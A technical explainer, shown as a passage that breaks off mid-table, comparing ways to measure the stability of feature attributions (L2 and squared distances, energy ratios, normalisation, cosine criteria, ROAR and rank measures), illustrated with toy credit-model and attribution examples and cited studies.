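# Measuring the stability of feature attributions: L2 distance, squared pixel differences, energy ratios and ROAR compared

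## What stability of an explanation means and how it is measured

A feature attribution assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a score that indicates how much it contributed to one prediction. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and researchers draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. In a credit model, the features are entries such as income and savings. The procedures that produce attributions are called explanation methods. An attribution is stable if it changes little in response to things that should not matter, such as faint noise in the picture or a new random seed.

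Unstable attributions can mislead people who act on them. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a refused loan applicant who tries to change the factors that the explanation gave for the refusal. This takes months, during which the applicant's other data or the bank's model may change slightly. If such a slight change would have produced a quite different explanation, the applicant may have worked on the wrong thing.

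Stability is different from correctness, though the two are easy to confuse. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) often appears beside the stability measures, but it measures correctness, by testing whether a method finds informative features.

### Attributions and the methods behind them

Take a toy credit model with three inputs: income, savings and postcode. It scores an applicant by whichever of two quantities is larger,

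$$f = \max(2 \cdot \text{income},\; 3 \cdot \text{savings}),$$

and ignores the postcode. An applicant with income 3.1 and savings 2 scores 6.2, because the income term wins. One attribution for this prediction is (2, 0, 0): a small rise in income would raise the score at twice the rate, and a small change in savings or postcode would do nothing.

The plain gradient scores each feature by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature. Five other methods recur in experiments on stability. Integrated Gradients averages those derivatives along a path, normally a straight line, from a reference input such as a black image to the real input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its real and reference values. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer in an image network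 by the gradient of the class score, which gives a coarse map of regions. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of the input and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Each of these methods relies on an assumption, and different assumptions give different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the main ones: the reference input for Integrated Gradients, the distribution of altered samples for LIME, and the meaning of a feature's "absence" for SHAP. It cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement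 is separate from instability, since two methods can contradict each other on every input even if each is perfectly stable.

### What may change

Mishra and colleagues sort the tests by what the experimenter alters.

Stability tests most commonly change the input. The experimenter keeps the model fixed and perturbs the data slightly, either at random or as an adversary would. The survey requires the model's predictions to stay the same or nearly so, because an explanation can reasonably change when the prediction does.

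An experimenter can instead alter the model and keep the input. Companies often retrain models on new data, and a dishonest one might show an auditor a model that predicts as well as the real one but yields explanations that hide its bias. This kind of test requires the original and altered models to have similar predictive performance. The survey also includes here a test in which researchers replace the trained network with a randomly initialised one. That test fits the category badly because a network with random weights no longer predicts well, so a good attribution should change.

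Researchers disagree about whether attributions should stay similar even after ordinary retraining. Several frameworks require different models trained on the same data to give similar explanations. *Categorization Scheme*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), rejects this requirement because two models can reach the same prediction by entirely different reasoning. On that view, an attribution that changes after retraining may accurately reflect a change in the model.

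The last thing to vary is the method itself, through its settings or random seed. LIME needs a number of samples and Integrated Gradients needs a reference input, but there is little clear guidance on choosing either. Mishra and colleagues found that varying the method was the least explored of the three. The simplest test is to rerun the method on the same input and model, changing only the seed. DFKI notes that this test is necessary only for methods that involve randomness. The plain gradient passes automatically if the model is deterministic.

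### Three choices inside every metric

Nearly all stability metrics fit one template. Write $c = (x, f, \theta)$ for the input, the model and the method's settings together, and $A(c)$ for the resulting attribution. Then

$$S(c) = \underset{c' \in N(c)}{\mathrm{Agg}}\; \frac{D\big(A(c),\, A(c')\big)}{w(c, c')}.$$

$N(c)$ is the neighbourhood, the set of changed versions that count as similar to the original. $D$ measures how far apart two attributions are, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is either the average or the maximum over the neighbourhood. The divisor $w$ is 1 in the simplest metrics. In others it is the size of the change, so that a large shift in the attribution counts for less if the input also changed a lot. A low $S$ means a stable attribution. Some metrics replace the distance $D with a similarity, in which case high values mean a stable attribution.

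The toy model shows how much these choices matter. A second applicant has income 2.9 and the same savings of 2. The score drops only from 6.2 to 6.0, but the savings term now determines it. The table gives the attributions for both applicants, with an all-zero reference input for Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

| Method | Income 3.1 | Income 2.9 | L2 distance | L2 distance after scaling each map to 0–1 |
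|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 3.61 | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | (6.2, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | 8.63 | 1.41 |
| SHAP | (3.2, 3.0, 0) | (2.9, 3.1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Integrated Gradients looks more than twice as unstable as the plain gradient when measured by raw L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. But both methods moved all their weight from income to savings. The gap comes only from the units of the scores, and scaling removes it. SHAP looks stable with or without scaling. However, if the test is whether the top feature stayed the same, SHAP fails along with the others, because its score for savings is now slightly higher than its score for income.

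DFKI's *Helper Functions*, a guide to the parts that metrics share, lists many options for $D$, including mean squared error, cosine distance, rank correlations, the overlap of the highest-scored features, and, for heat maps, image-comparison scores such as the structural similarity index. It treats scaling as a separate step, which many metrics need because attribution methods produce scores on quite different ranges.

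The choice of neighbourhood matters at least as much. According to DFKI, metrics that compare nearby inputs differ mainly in how they define "nearby". Some use every input within a fixed radius, some use the nearest neighbours in a dataset, and some use only inputs with the same predicted label. For text, a neighbour may be the same sentence with synonyms swapped in. If income in the toy model varies evenly within 0.05 of 3.1, the plain gradient never changes, so any metric gives a perfect stability score. If income varies within 0.2 of 3.1 instead, the gradient flips for the quarter of the range that lies below 3.

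With that wider range, the choice between average and worst case also matters, because the plain gradient changes by about 0.90 on average and 3.61 at worst. A user concerned about ordinary noise will want the average, but one worried about manipulation needs the worst case. The true worst case is hard to find in a real network, so software often uses the largest change among a handful of random samples. Ten random draws from the wider range would miss the flip about 6 percent of the time.

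### A stable explanation can be worthless

An explanation method that returns (0, 0, 1) for every applicant puts all the weight on postcode, the one feature that the model ignores. Yet the distance between any two of its attributions is zero, so $S$ is zero for every neighbourhood and every $D$, in both the average and the worst case, and no method can be more stable. An image method that returns the same map for every picture is just as stable. Its map gives no information about the model, and no stability metric can detect this.

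The constant map lacks faithfulness, which is how well an attribution identifies the features the model relies on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a DFKI review of evaluation metrics, gives the example of a method that names the same concept for every input. This method would get the best possible scores on continuity and consistency, the review's two terms for stability, but would be unlikely to be correct. The review therefore treats faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, as the foundation and ranks stability after it, as important but less crucial.

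The toy model also shows the reverse case. The plain gradient flips between two nearly identical applicants, and this is correct because the term that sets the score changed. Requiring similar predictions does not exclude this pair, since 6.2 and 6.0 are similar. DFKI mentions metrics that measure distance in the model's internal activations as well as at its input or output, which comes closer to checking whether the model did the same thing for both inputs. Without such a check, it is impossible to tell from a bad stability score alone whether the explanation method or the model itself changes abruptly between similar inputs.

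### How two catalogues file the measures

In the final version of their VXAI review, published in 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 publications that proposed metrics and merged the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity, six address continuity (changes to the input or the model), and two address consistency (repeated runs and changed settings).

Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks, offers more than 35 metrics in six categories. Eight of them measure robustness, including the local Lipschitz estimate (the largest ratio found between change in the attribution and change in the input) and max-sensitivity and average sensitivity (the largest and the mean change in the attribution when the input is perturbed within a fixed radius). Quantus does not include ROAR, but it lists a related metric, ROAD, under faithfulness.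 ROAD replaces the top-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and tests the model without retraining it.

| What the test does | VXAI review | Quantus |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the attributions of nearby inputs | Continuity | Robustness |
| Repeats the method on the same input and model | Consistency | No metric |
| Varies the method's settings | Consistency | No metric |
| Randomises the model's weights and compares attributions | Fidelity | Randomisation |
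| Removes top-ranked pixels, no retraining (ROAD) | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Removes top-ranked features and retrains (ROAR) | Fidelity | No metric |

Neither catalogue treats removing features as a test of stability. The gaps in the last column mean that someone who runs the whole robustness category of Quantus has tested only changes to the input. The toolkit's developers also warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified these implementations. *NObSP* (2026), a paper on a new attribution method, cites Quantus as a comprehensive toolkit but argues that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods. It gives the example that changing single pixels is poorly suited to the coarse maps of the Grad-CAM family.

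L2 distance, pixel-wise squared distance and energy ratios can each serve as $D$ in the template, since they take two attributions and return a number. (An energy ratio compares the squared size of one map or difference with that of another, and papers differ on which ones they use.) A complete stability test also needs a fixed neighbourhood and a choice between average and worst case. ROAR, by contrast, is a whole experiment that deletes features across a dataset, trains new models and reports the accuracy that remains. It does not compare two attributions. According to DFKI, ROAR's result describes the average informativeness of the features a method selects and does not assess any individual explanation.

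Removing features and retraining can still test stability, as in the Normalized Movement Rate, which DFKI describes. This method follows much the same procedure as ROAR but recomputes the attribution after each retraining and measures how far the remaining features have moved in the ranking. Large movements suggest that redundant features are substituting for one another.

The names of these concepts and metrics are an unreliable guide to what they mean. Mishra and colleagues found that researchers use "sensitivity" and "robustness" for much the same idea, and that some reserve "stability" for the effect of a method's settings. Quantus classes "Consistency" as a robustness metric, but it measures how often inputs with the same explanation get the same predicted label. Its "Top-K Intersection" compares an attribution with a hand-drawn mask of the object rather than with another attribution.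 ROAR is also the name of a different algorithm, which looks for changes an applicant could make to reverse a decision and that would still work after the model is updated.

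## Squared pixel differences, L2 distance and energy ratios

The plainest way to compare two attribution maps is to subtract one from the other, score by score. Write $u$ and $v$ for the attributions before and after some change, each with $d$ scores. The pixel-wise squared distance is

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i-v_i)^2 .$$

Dividing this sum by $d$ gives the mean squared error, and taking the square root of the sum gives the L2 distance $\|u-v\|_2$. Doing both gives the root mean square error. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, describes the root mean square error as a way to compare an attribution map with a map of where people looked, but the formula works for any two maps of the same size.

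For a fixed $d$, these four numbers rise and fall together, so they all rank a set of map pairs in the same order. But they can rank methods differently once a researcher averages over images. Suppose one method's maps move by an L2 distance of 1 on each of two images, while another method's maps move by 0 and 1.8. The second method has the lower mean L2 distance (0.9 against 1) but the higher mean squared distance (1.62 against 1). A mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance (here 0.81 + 0.81), so the mean squared distance also increases when the changes vary more between images. Someone interested in the typical change would prefer the mean L2 distance, while someone worried about occasional large changes would prefer the mean squared distance.

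Papers do not always distinguish the plain norm from the squared norm. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) defines average sensitivity with the plain norm in its main text and with the squared norm in its appendix. The choice matters less for max-sensitivity on a single image, because the largest distance also has the largest square, but it matters again when the maxima are averaged over many images.

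### Doubling a map and swapping its top features

Take a model with four features and three attributions:

$$a=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,0),\qquad b=2a=(1.2,\,0.6,\,0.2,\,0),\qquad c=(0.3,\,0.6,\,0.1,\,0).$$

In $b$ every score has doubled. In $c$ the two most important features have traded places.

| Measure | $a$ to $b$ (doubling) | $a$ to $c$ (swap) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Mean squared error | 0.115 | 0.045 |
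| L2 distance | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All three distances are larger between $a$ and its doubled version $b$ than between $a$ and $c$. Yet $b$ has the same ranking and proportions as $a$, and plotting software that scales its colours to each map would draw the two identically. In $c$, a different feature is the most important.

Cosine similarity, in the last row, gives the opposite verdict. It is the cosine of the angle between the two attributions,

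$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2},$$

and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The length of either attribution has no effect on it. The squared distance, by contrast, mixes length and direction:

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2-2\,\|u\|_2\|v\|_2\cos(u,v).$$

Both maps have the same length in the swap, so the 0.18 comes entirely from direction. The doubling changes only the length, which accounts for all of the 0.46.

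Cosine similarity is not always a better measure than L2 distance, because it ignores a doubling of all the scores, which can matter. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, so if the total doubles while both outputs stay the same, the calculation has gone wrong. A doubled gradient means that the model now reacts twice as strongly to small changes. This is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know which feature matters most, but it matters a good deal to an applicant working out how much a higher income would help. For this reason, *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) proposes both cosine similarity and a second robustness score that also counts magnitude.

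### Readings of "energy ratio"

In signal processing, the energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values, so the energy of an attribution $u$ would be $\|u\|_2^2$. "Energy ratio" has no settled definition as a measure of stability and can be read in at least three ways. DFKI's list of similarity measures for attributions does not include it.

| Reading | Formula | Doubling | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
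| Energy of the change over original energy | $\|v-u\|_2^2/\|u\|_2^2$ | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| New energy over original energy | $\|v\|_2^2/\|u\|_2^2$ | 4 | 1 |
| Share of attribution inside a region (here the first two features) | $\sum_{i\in R}\lvert v_i\rvert/\sum_i \lvert v_i\rvert$ | 0.9 before and after | 0.9 before and after |

Of these measures, the energy of the change divided by the energy of the original map is the closest to a stability measure. It is a squared distance without units, so multiplying both maps by ten leaves it unchanged. For an original map $u$ and a changed map $v$, it equals $1+r^2-2r\cos(u,v)$, where $r=\|v\|_2/\|u\|_2$. An unrelated map, orthogonal to the original and with the same energy, scores 2. A map that has vanished scores 1, the same as one that has harmlessly doubled. The ratio also depends on which map comes first, so doubling a map scores 1 but halving it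 back scores 0.25. If the original map is close to zero, the ratio can be enormous for a change nobody would notice.

Something very like this ratio appears in NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a worked example from a toolkit for testing image models on altered pictures. (A saliency map is an attribution map for an image.) The code divides the squared difference between two maps by the square root of the product of their energies:

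$$\frac{\|u-v\|_2^2}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}=r+\frac{1}{r}-2\cos(u,v).$$

This gives 0.5 for the doubling and 0.39 for the swap, which is the same order as L2 distance gives. The result doesn't depend on which map comes first, and a vanishing map now scores infinitely badly instead of 1. The function's name in the code refers to a sum of squared differences, so searching for "energy ratio" would not find it.

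The ratio of new energy to original energy measures only overall size. It is a perfect 1 for the swap, and would also be 1 for a map of pure noise with the same total energy. Unlike cosine similarity, it can show that a method's scores have become much larger or smaller, so it is sensible to use the two measures together. They also determine the ratio of the change's energy to the original energy, by the formula above.

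Energy ratios can also be confused with other ratios, so a paper that reports one has to give the formula. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes relative stability, which divides the relative change in the attribution by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. A table of robustness metrics in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) lists a "Stability Ratio (ROAR)", which requires retraining the model.

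### The energy game is a test of location

The share of attribution inside a region has a literature of its own, and there "energy" usually means the sum of the scores and not of their squares. It grew out of the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest pixel of a map falls on the right object. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the hit or miss with the proportion of the whole map that falls inside the object's bounding box, under the name "energy-based pointing game". *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) gives the formula, with $S$ for the map and $G$ for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

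$$\mathrm{EBPG}=\frac{\|S\odot G\|_1}{\|S\|_1}.$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Using squares instead of absolute values would raise the share for $a$ from 0.9 to 0.98.

The same quantity is called the "saliency ratio" in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) and "proportional energy" in the code of mednet, a medical-imaging library. *Explaining What Machines See* uses a similar measure, the in-out importance ratio, which divides the average absolute score inside the box by the average outside it. This ratio is 9 for all three maps, from 0.45 / 0.05 for $a$ and $c$ and 0.9 / 0.1 for $b$.

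All of these score one map against an object. To measure stability with them, an experimenter has to compute the share before and after a change and compare the two. The comparison detects only attribution that crosses the region's border, so an attribution can be rearranged completely within the object's outline without changing the share. If the region is the first two features, the swap happens entirely inside it and the share stays at 0.9. If the region is the first feature alone, the share is 0.6 for $a$ and $b$ but 0.3 for $c$, so the swap shows.

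In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) use different measures for accuracy and stability. They measure accuracy as the share of a map's mass that falls inside the object's outline, after widening the outline slightly. Two of their example maps count as hits in the pointing game, though one has 61.6 percent of its mass on the correct object and the other only 14.7 percent. They measure stability as the rank correlation between the map of an image and the map of a zoomed or shifted version of it.

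Even as a measure of location, the share must be interpreted carefully. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, computed it under the name "Energy Game" on 1,500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet50 image classifier. The plain gradient scored 0.47 on an ordinary model and 0.60 on one trained to withstand adversarial inputs, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 and 0.65. A flat map scores the fraction of the picture that the box covers, and the experiment allowed boxes of up to 80 percent of the picture, so a score near 0.5 may be no better than that of a map with no information in it. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also found that many boxes missed relevant objects or included too much else. A more serious problem is that a model may really be relying on the background. A faithful map of such a model would get a low share, which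 would reflect a fault in the model rather than in the map.

### Scale, image size and moved spots

Multiplying both attributions by 10 multiplies their L2 distance by 10 and their squared distance by 100. Image scales vary in practice, and converting the same pair of maps from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 255 multiplies their L2 distance by 255 and their squared distance by about 65,000.

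Turning the distance into a score between 0 and 1 does not help. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index as

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an attribution and those obtained after small, non-adversarial changes. If the distance is plain L2 and the change is the swap from $a$ to $c$, the index is 0.70. If the same method reported its scores ten times larger, it would be 0.19, and at a hundredth of the size it would be 0.996. The index preserves the order of the drifts, as its authors intend, but "0.9 is reliable" would mean nothing without a fixed scale for the attributions. The definition leaves the choice of distance open, and Sengupta and colleagues allow cosine and rank-based measures as complements that pick up changes in direction or order.

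Image size has a similar effect. If every pixel's score changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in an image of $d$ pixels, the L2 distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the distance is 3.2 for a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image and 22.4 for a standard 224 by 224 ImageNet crop. That is seven times as large, and the squared distance is 49 times as large. A threshold tuned on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be reused for ImageNet.

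Mean squared error removes this growth by dividing by $d$. This is right if the changed area grows with the image, but if the area stays the same, it makes the change look smaller in larger images. Suppose the scores in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels change by 1 and all others stay the same. The squared distance is 100 at either image size, but the mean squared error is 0.098 for the small image and 0.002 for the large one, because the larger average includes many more unchanged pixels.

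These measures all ignore where pixels lie in relation to one another. If a map is zero except for one pixel with a score of 1, moving that score to the next pixel gives a squared distance of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0, and so does moving it to the far corner of the image. Removing the score gives a squared distance of only 1, so losing the spot entirely counts as a smaller change than moving it by one pixel.

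Blurry maps soften this, since a slightly shifted blob overlaps its old position. For a bell-shaped spot with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels that shifts by $s$ pixels, the energy of the change over the original energy is

$$2\left(1-e^{-s^2/4\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma=5$, a shift of 1 pixel gives 0.02, a shift of 5 gives 0.44, and a shift of 20 gives 1.96. Anything further gives practically 2, so the value no longer reflects how far the spot has moved. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM will also tend to look more stable than sharp gradient maps under small shifts, simply because their spots are wide. Earth mover's distance, one of the alternatives that DFKI lists, measures how far the attribution would have to move, so it does not level off. If the experimenter has moved the picture, the original map should be moved with it before any comparison, as Raatikainen and Rahtu do.

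A small distance also does not guarantee that two attributions have the same top-ranked features, as the SHAP scores of the two loan applicants showed. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2022) raises this objection to all such norms, because they count every feature equally. Rank measures are meant to address this problem.

### What normalising the maps does

Scaling removed the gap between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the credit model, but the result depends on what each map is divided by. The table gives the squared distances in the running example for different divisors.

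| Each map divided by | Doubling | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| The sum of its scores | 0 | 0.18 |
| Its L2 length | 0 | 0.39 |
| Its largest score | 0 | 0.50 |

Every divisor removes the effect of the doubling, but the measured size of the swap varies by a factor of almost three depending on the divisor. Results from two papers that both report "normalised squared distance" may therefore not be comparable.

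Dividing each map by its L2 length gives both maps length 1, so their squared distance is $2-2\cos(u,v)$. L2 distance and cosine similarity therefore give the same order for a single set of pairs, and the choice between them only matters for maps of unequal length. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales maps to unit norm in this way before computing max-sensitivity, so that methods with different ranges can be compared.

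Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prefer to divide each map by the square root of its average squared score. This is the L2 length again, apart from a factor for the number of pixels, and it makes the mean squared error independent of both scale and image size. They then expand the result. If the maps have means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$, covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ and average squared scores $m_u$ and $m_v$, the normalised error is

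$$2-2\,\frac{\sigma_{uv}+\mu_u\mu_v}{\sqrt{m_u m_v}}.$$

The normalised error is 2 for two maps with no covariance and means near zero. Without the normalisation, the error would be $\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+(\mu_u-\mu_v)^2-2\sigma_{uv}$, which grows with the variance of the maps even if their relation to each other stays the same.

The product of the means in that formula matters when researchers take absolute values before comparing maps, as many do, because both means are then positive. Two unrelated maps of absolute Gaussian noise have an expected cosine similarity of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, and a normalised error of 0.73 instead of 2. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.80 is much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Subtracting each map's mean first turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation and removes the baseline; for the swap, the figure drops from 0.80 to 0.57.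 However, Binder and colleagues have a reason not to subtract the mean, because in the methods they study a score of zero means "no contribution", while a map's average score has no particular meaning.

Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. If an attribution changes from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5), the feature that supported the prediction now opposes it and vice versa, but the absolute values are identical. Min-max scaling, which rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, moves the zero point of signed scores. It turns (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 0.5, 1), so a feature with no influence gets a score of 0.5.

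Dividing by the largest score is common and works well for pictures, but Binder and colleagues argue against it for measurement because a maximum is a noisy statistic. The maximum depends on a single pixel, and the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows with $n$. Suppose that in $a$ the fourth feature jumps from 0 to 1.2 and nothing else changes. After division by the maximum, the top feature falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 0.25, so one spike looks like a change in every other score.

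### The case against a pure L2 criterion

Scale matters most when comparing different models. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the plain gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest point they could find where the predicted class changes. On ImageNet, the L2 distance was 8.48 for the ordinary ResNet50 and 0.41 for one of the adversarially trained versions. They interpreted the drop as better alignment between the two gradients. Better alignment may well explain some of the drop, but shorter gradients would also reduce the distance, and the two effects can't be separated using the raw distance alone.

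Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, turned this worry into a proof. They call a criterion normalisation-invariant if two models whose gradients are identical after scaling to unit length always get the same value. The L2 criterion for a model $g$ and a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$\Gamma_{L2}(g)=\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|_2 .$$

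If the parameters of a network's final fully connected layer are multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$, the raw class scores are also multiplied by $\alpha$, so the predicted class stays the same for every input. The gradients and $\Gamma_{L2}$ are multiplied by $\alpha$ too. With $\alpha=0.1$, the model therefore looks ten times as stable, even though its gradients are unchanged once they are scaled to unit length.

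Their alternative is the cosine criterion

$$\Gamma_{\cos}(g)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla g(x+\delta),\nabla g(x)\big)\Big),$$

in which $\alpha$ cancels. For a small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of a unit vector $\hat\delta$ they also prove the bound

$$\Gamma_{\cos}\le\frac{\varepsilon\,\|H\|_F+O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla g(x+\varepsilon\hat\delta)\|_2},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at $x$, which describes how quickly the gradient turns. Earlier defences had trained models to keep $H$ small. Shrinking the whole network makes $H$ small as well, but it shrinks the gradient in the denominator by the same factor, and the bound does not improve.

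An experiment by Joo and colleagues gives evidence of how much this loophole matters in real training. They trained ResNet18 classifiers with different penalties, then compared the gradient map of each test image with the maps of randomly perturbed copies.

| Penalty added in training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 cosine | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-100 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
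| None | 94.0 | 0.724 | 79.0 | 0.790 |
| Size of second derivatives | 93.3 | 0.864 | 78.9 | 0.830 |
| L2 criterion | 93.3 | 0.908 | 78.0 | 0.913 |
| L2 and cosine criteria | 93.0 | 0.931 | 78.0 | 0.942 |

The L2 penalty alone delivered at least four fifths of the total gain in cosine similarity on both datasets. So these networks mostly did not satisfy the L2 criterion by shrinking their gradients, though the proof shows that they could have. The further gain from the cosine penalty is partly built in, because training optimised a quantity close to the cosine similarity score. The insertion test gives more independent evidence. It reveals pixels in order of their attribution and records the model's probability for the true class. On CIFAR-10, the insertion score rose from 49.3 with the L2 penalty to 53.4 with both penalties. These classifiers were small even by the standards of the time,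 and only the paper's algebra carries over to other networks.

Joo and colleagues kept the L2 term because cosine similarity also has a weakness. A model could keep the gradient's direction steady around an image while the gradient's length falls almost to zero at the boundary of that neighbourhood, and the direction could flip just beyond it. Cosine similarity is also unreliable for any attribution close to zero, because the attribution's direction then depends mostly on noise. When they gave the cosine penalty too much weight, some models learned to produce maps that highlighted edges regardless of the picture. Like a constant map, these maps had very high similarity under noise but a low insertion score.

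### Several quality metrics are squared distances

Squared L2 distance also turns up in metrics that have nothing to do with stability. Decker and colleagues define a class of generalised L2 metrics, which score an attribution $\phi(x)$ by

$$Q(\phi(x))=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\gamma_1\phi(x)-\gamma_2\|_2^2\right].$$

The matrix $\gamma_1$ extracts some information from the attribution, $\gamma_2$ is the answer it ought to give, and the expectation runs over random choices of both. A low $Q$ is good. Different choices give different metrics:

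| Metric | $\gamma_1$ extracts | $\gamma_2$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity (squared form) | The whole attribution | The attribution of a perturbed input |
| Infidelity | The total score of some altered features | The actual drop in the model's output |
| Alignment | The whole attribution | A map that an expert would expect |
| Attribution outside a region | The scores outside the region | Zero |

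Infidelity, a faithfulness metric, treats scale differently and counts the doubling in $b$ as an error. Suppose that removing the first two features lowers the model's output by 0.9. Their scores add up to 0.9 in $a$, which matches the drop, and to 1.8 in $b$, which gives a squared error of 0.81. They also add up to 0.9 in $c$, so this query does not detect the swap. A second query that removes only the first feature would distinguish $a$ from $c$. The metric for attribution outside a region resembles the energy game, but it squares the scores and does not divide by the total, so it gives 0.01 for $a$ and $c$ and 0.04 for $b$. Decker and colleagues take absolute values and divide each map by its maximum before comparing methods, which removes the difference between $a$ and $b$.

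The common form is useful because squared distances behave predictably under averaging. Suppose several methods explain the same prediction, and a perturbation changes their attributions by $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$. A combined attribution with weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1 changes by $\bar\Delta=\sum_i\omega_i\Delta_i$, and

$$\|\bar\Delta\|_2^2=\sum_i\omega_i\|\Delta_i\|_2^2-\sum_i\omega_i\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

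The combination is therefore never less stable than the weighted average of its parts, and it gains the most stability when the parts change in different ways. If one method's scores change by (0.3, −0.3) and another's by (−0.3, 0.3), their plain average does not change. Decker and colleagues prove the matching result for their whole class, and finding the best weights becomes a quadratic problem that standard software can solve.

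Averaging several attribution methods guarantees a result no worse than the methods' average, but the result can be worse than the best single method. On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18, the plain gradient had an average sensitivity of 0.964, and Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, had 0.483. The simple mean of seven methods had an average sensitivity of 0.529, worse than Guided Backpropagation alone. Choosing the weights to minimise average sensitivity reduced it to 0.410.

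The metrics are not interchangeable, even though they share a formula. In a second experiment on ResNet18, with a different set of seven methods, weights chosen for stability gave an infidelity of 2.96, slightly worse than the 2.93 from a simple mean. Weights chosen for infidelity lowered it to 2.60.

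## Rankings, top features and image similarity

People often read only the top of an explanation, such as the three main reasons a loan was refused. Ranking measures suit this use because they compare the order of the scores and ignore their sizes.

### Measures of order

The simplest of them is top-k intersection. If $S_k(u)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features in attribution $u$, then two attributions have the overlap

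$$\frac{|S_k(u)\cap S_k(v)|}{k}.$$

Top-$k$ intersection became a standard measure after *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) used it to show how attacks affect attributions. It ignores the order of features within the top $k$ and all features ranked below them.

Rank correlations use the whole list. Let $R_i$ and $Q_i$ be the ranks of feature $i$ in the two attributions. With $d$ features and no ties, Spearman's rho is

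$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (R_i-Q_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features. It counts the pairs that keep their order ($C$) and the pairs that reverse it ($D$), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for unrelated ones.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a version for finite lists. With $A_\ell$ for the top-$\ell$ intersection, it is

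$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^dA_d.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight decreases down the list. The last term makes identical lists score 1. Hwang and colleagues set $p=1-1/d$, which is 0.75 for four features.

The table shows these measures for $a=(0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0)$ from the previous section. The first column shows the change from $a$ to $c$, which swaps the top two features.

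| Measure | First and second swap ($a$ to $c$) | Third and fourth swap | First falls to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 intersection | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 intersection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top-3 intersection | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
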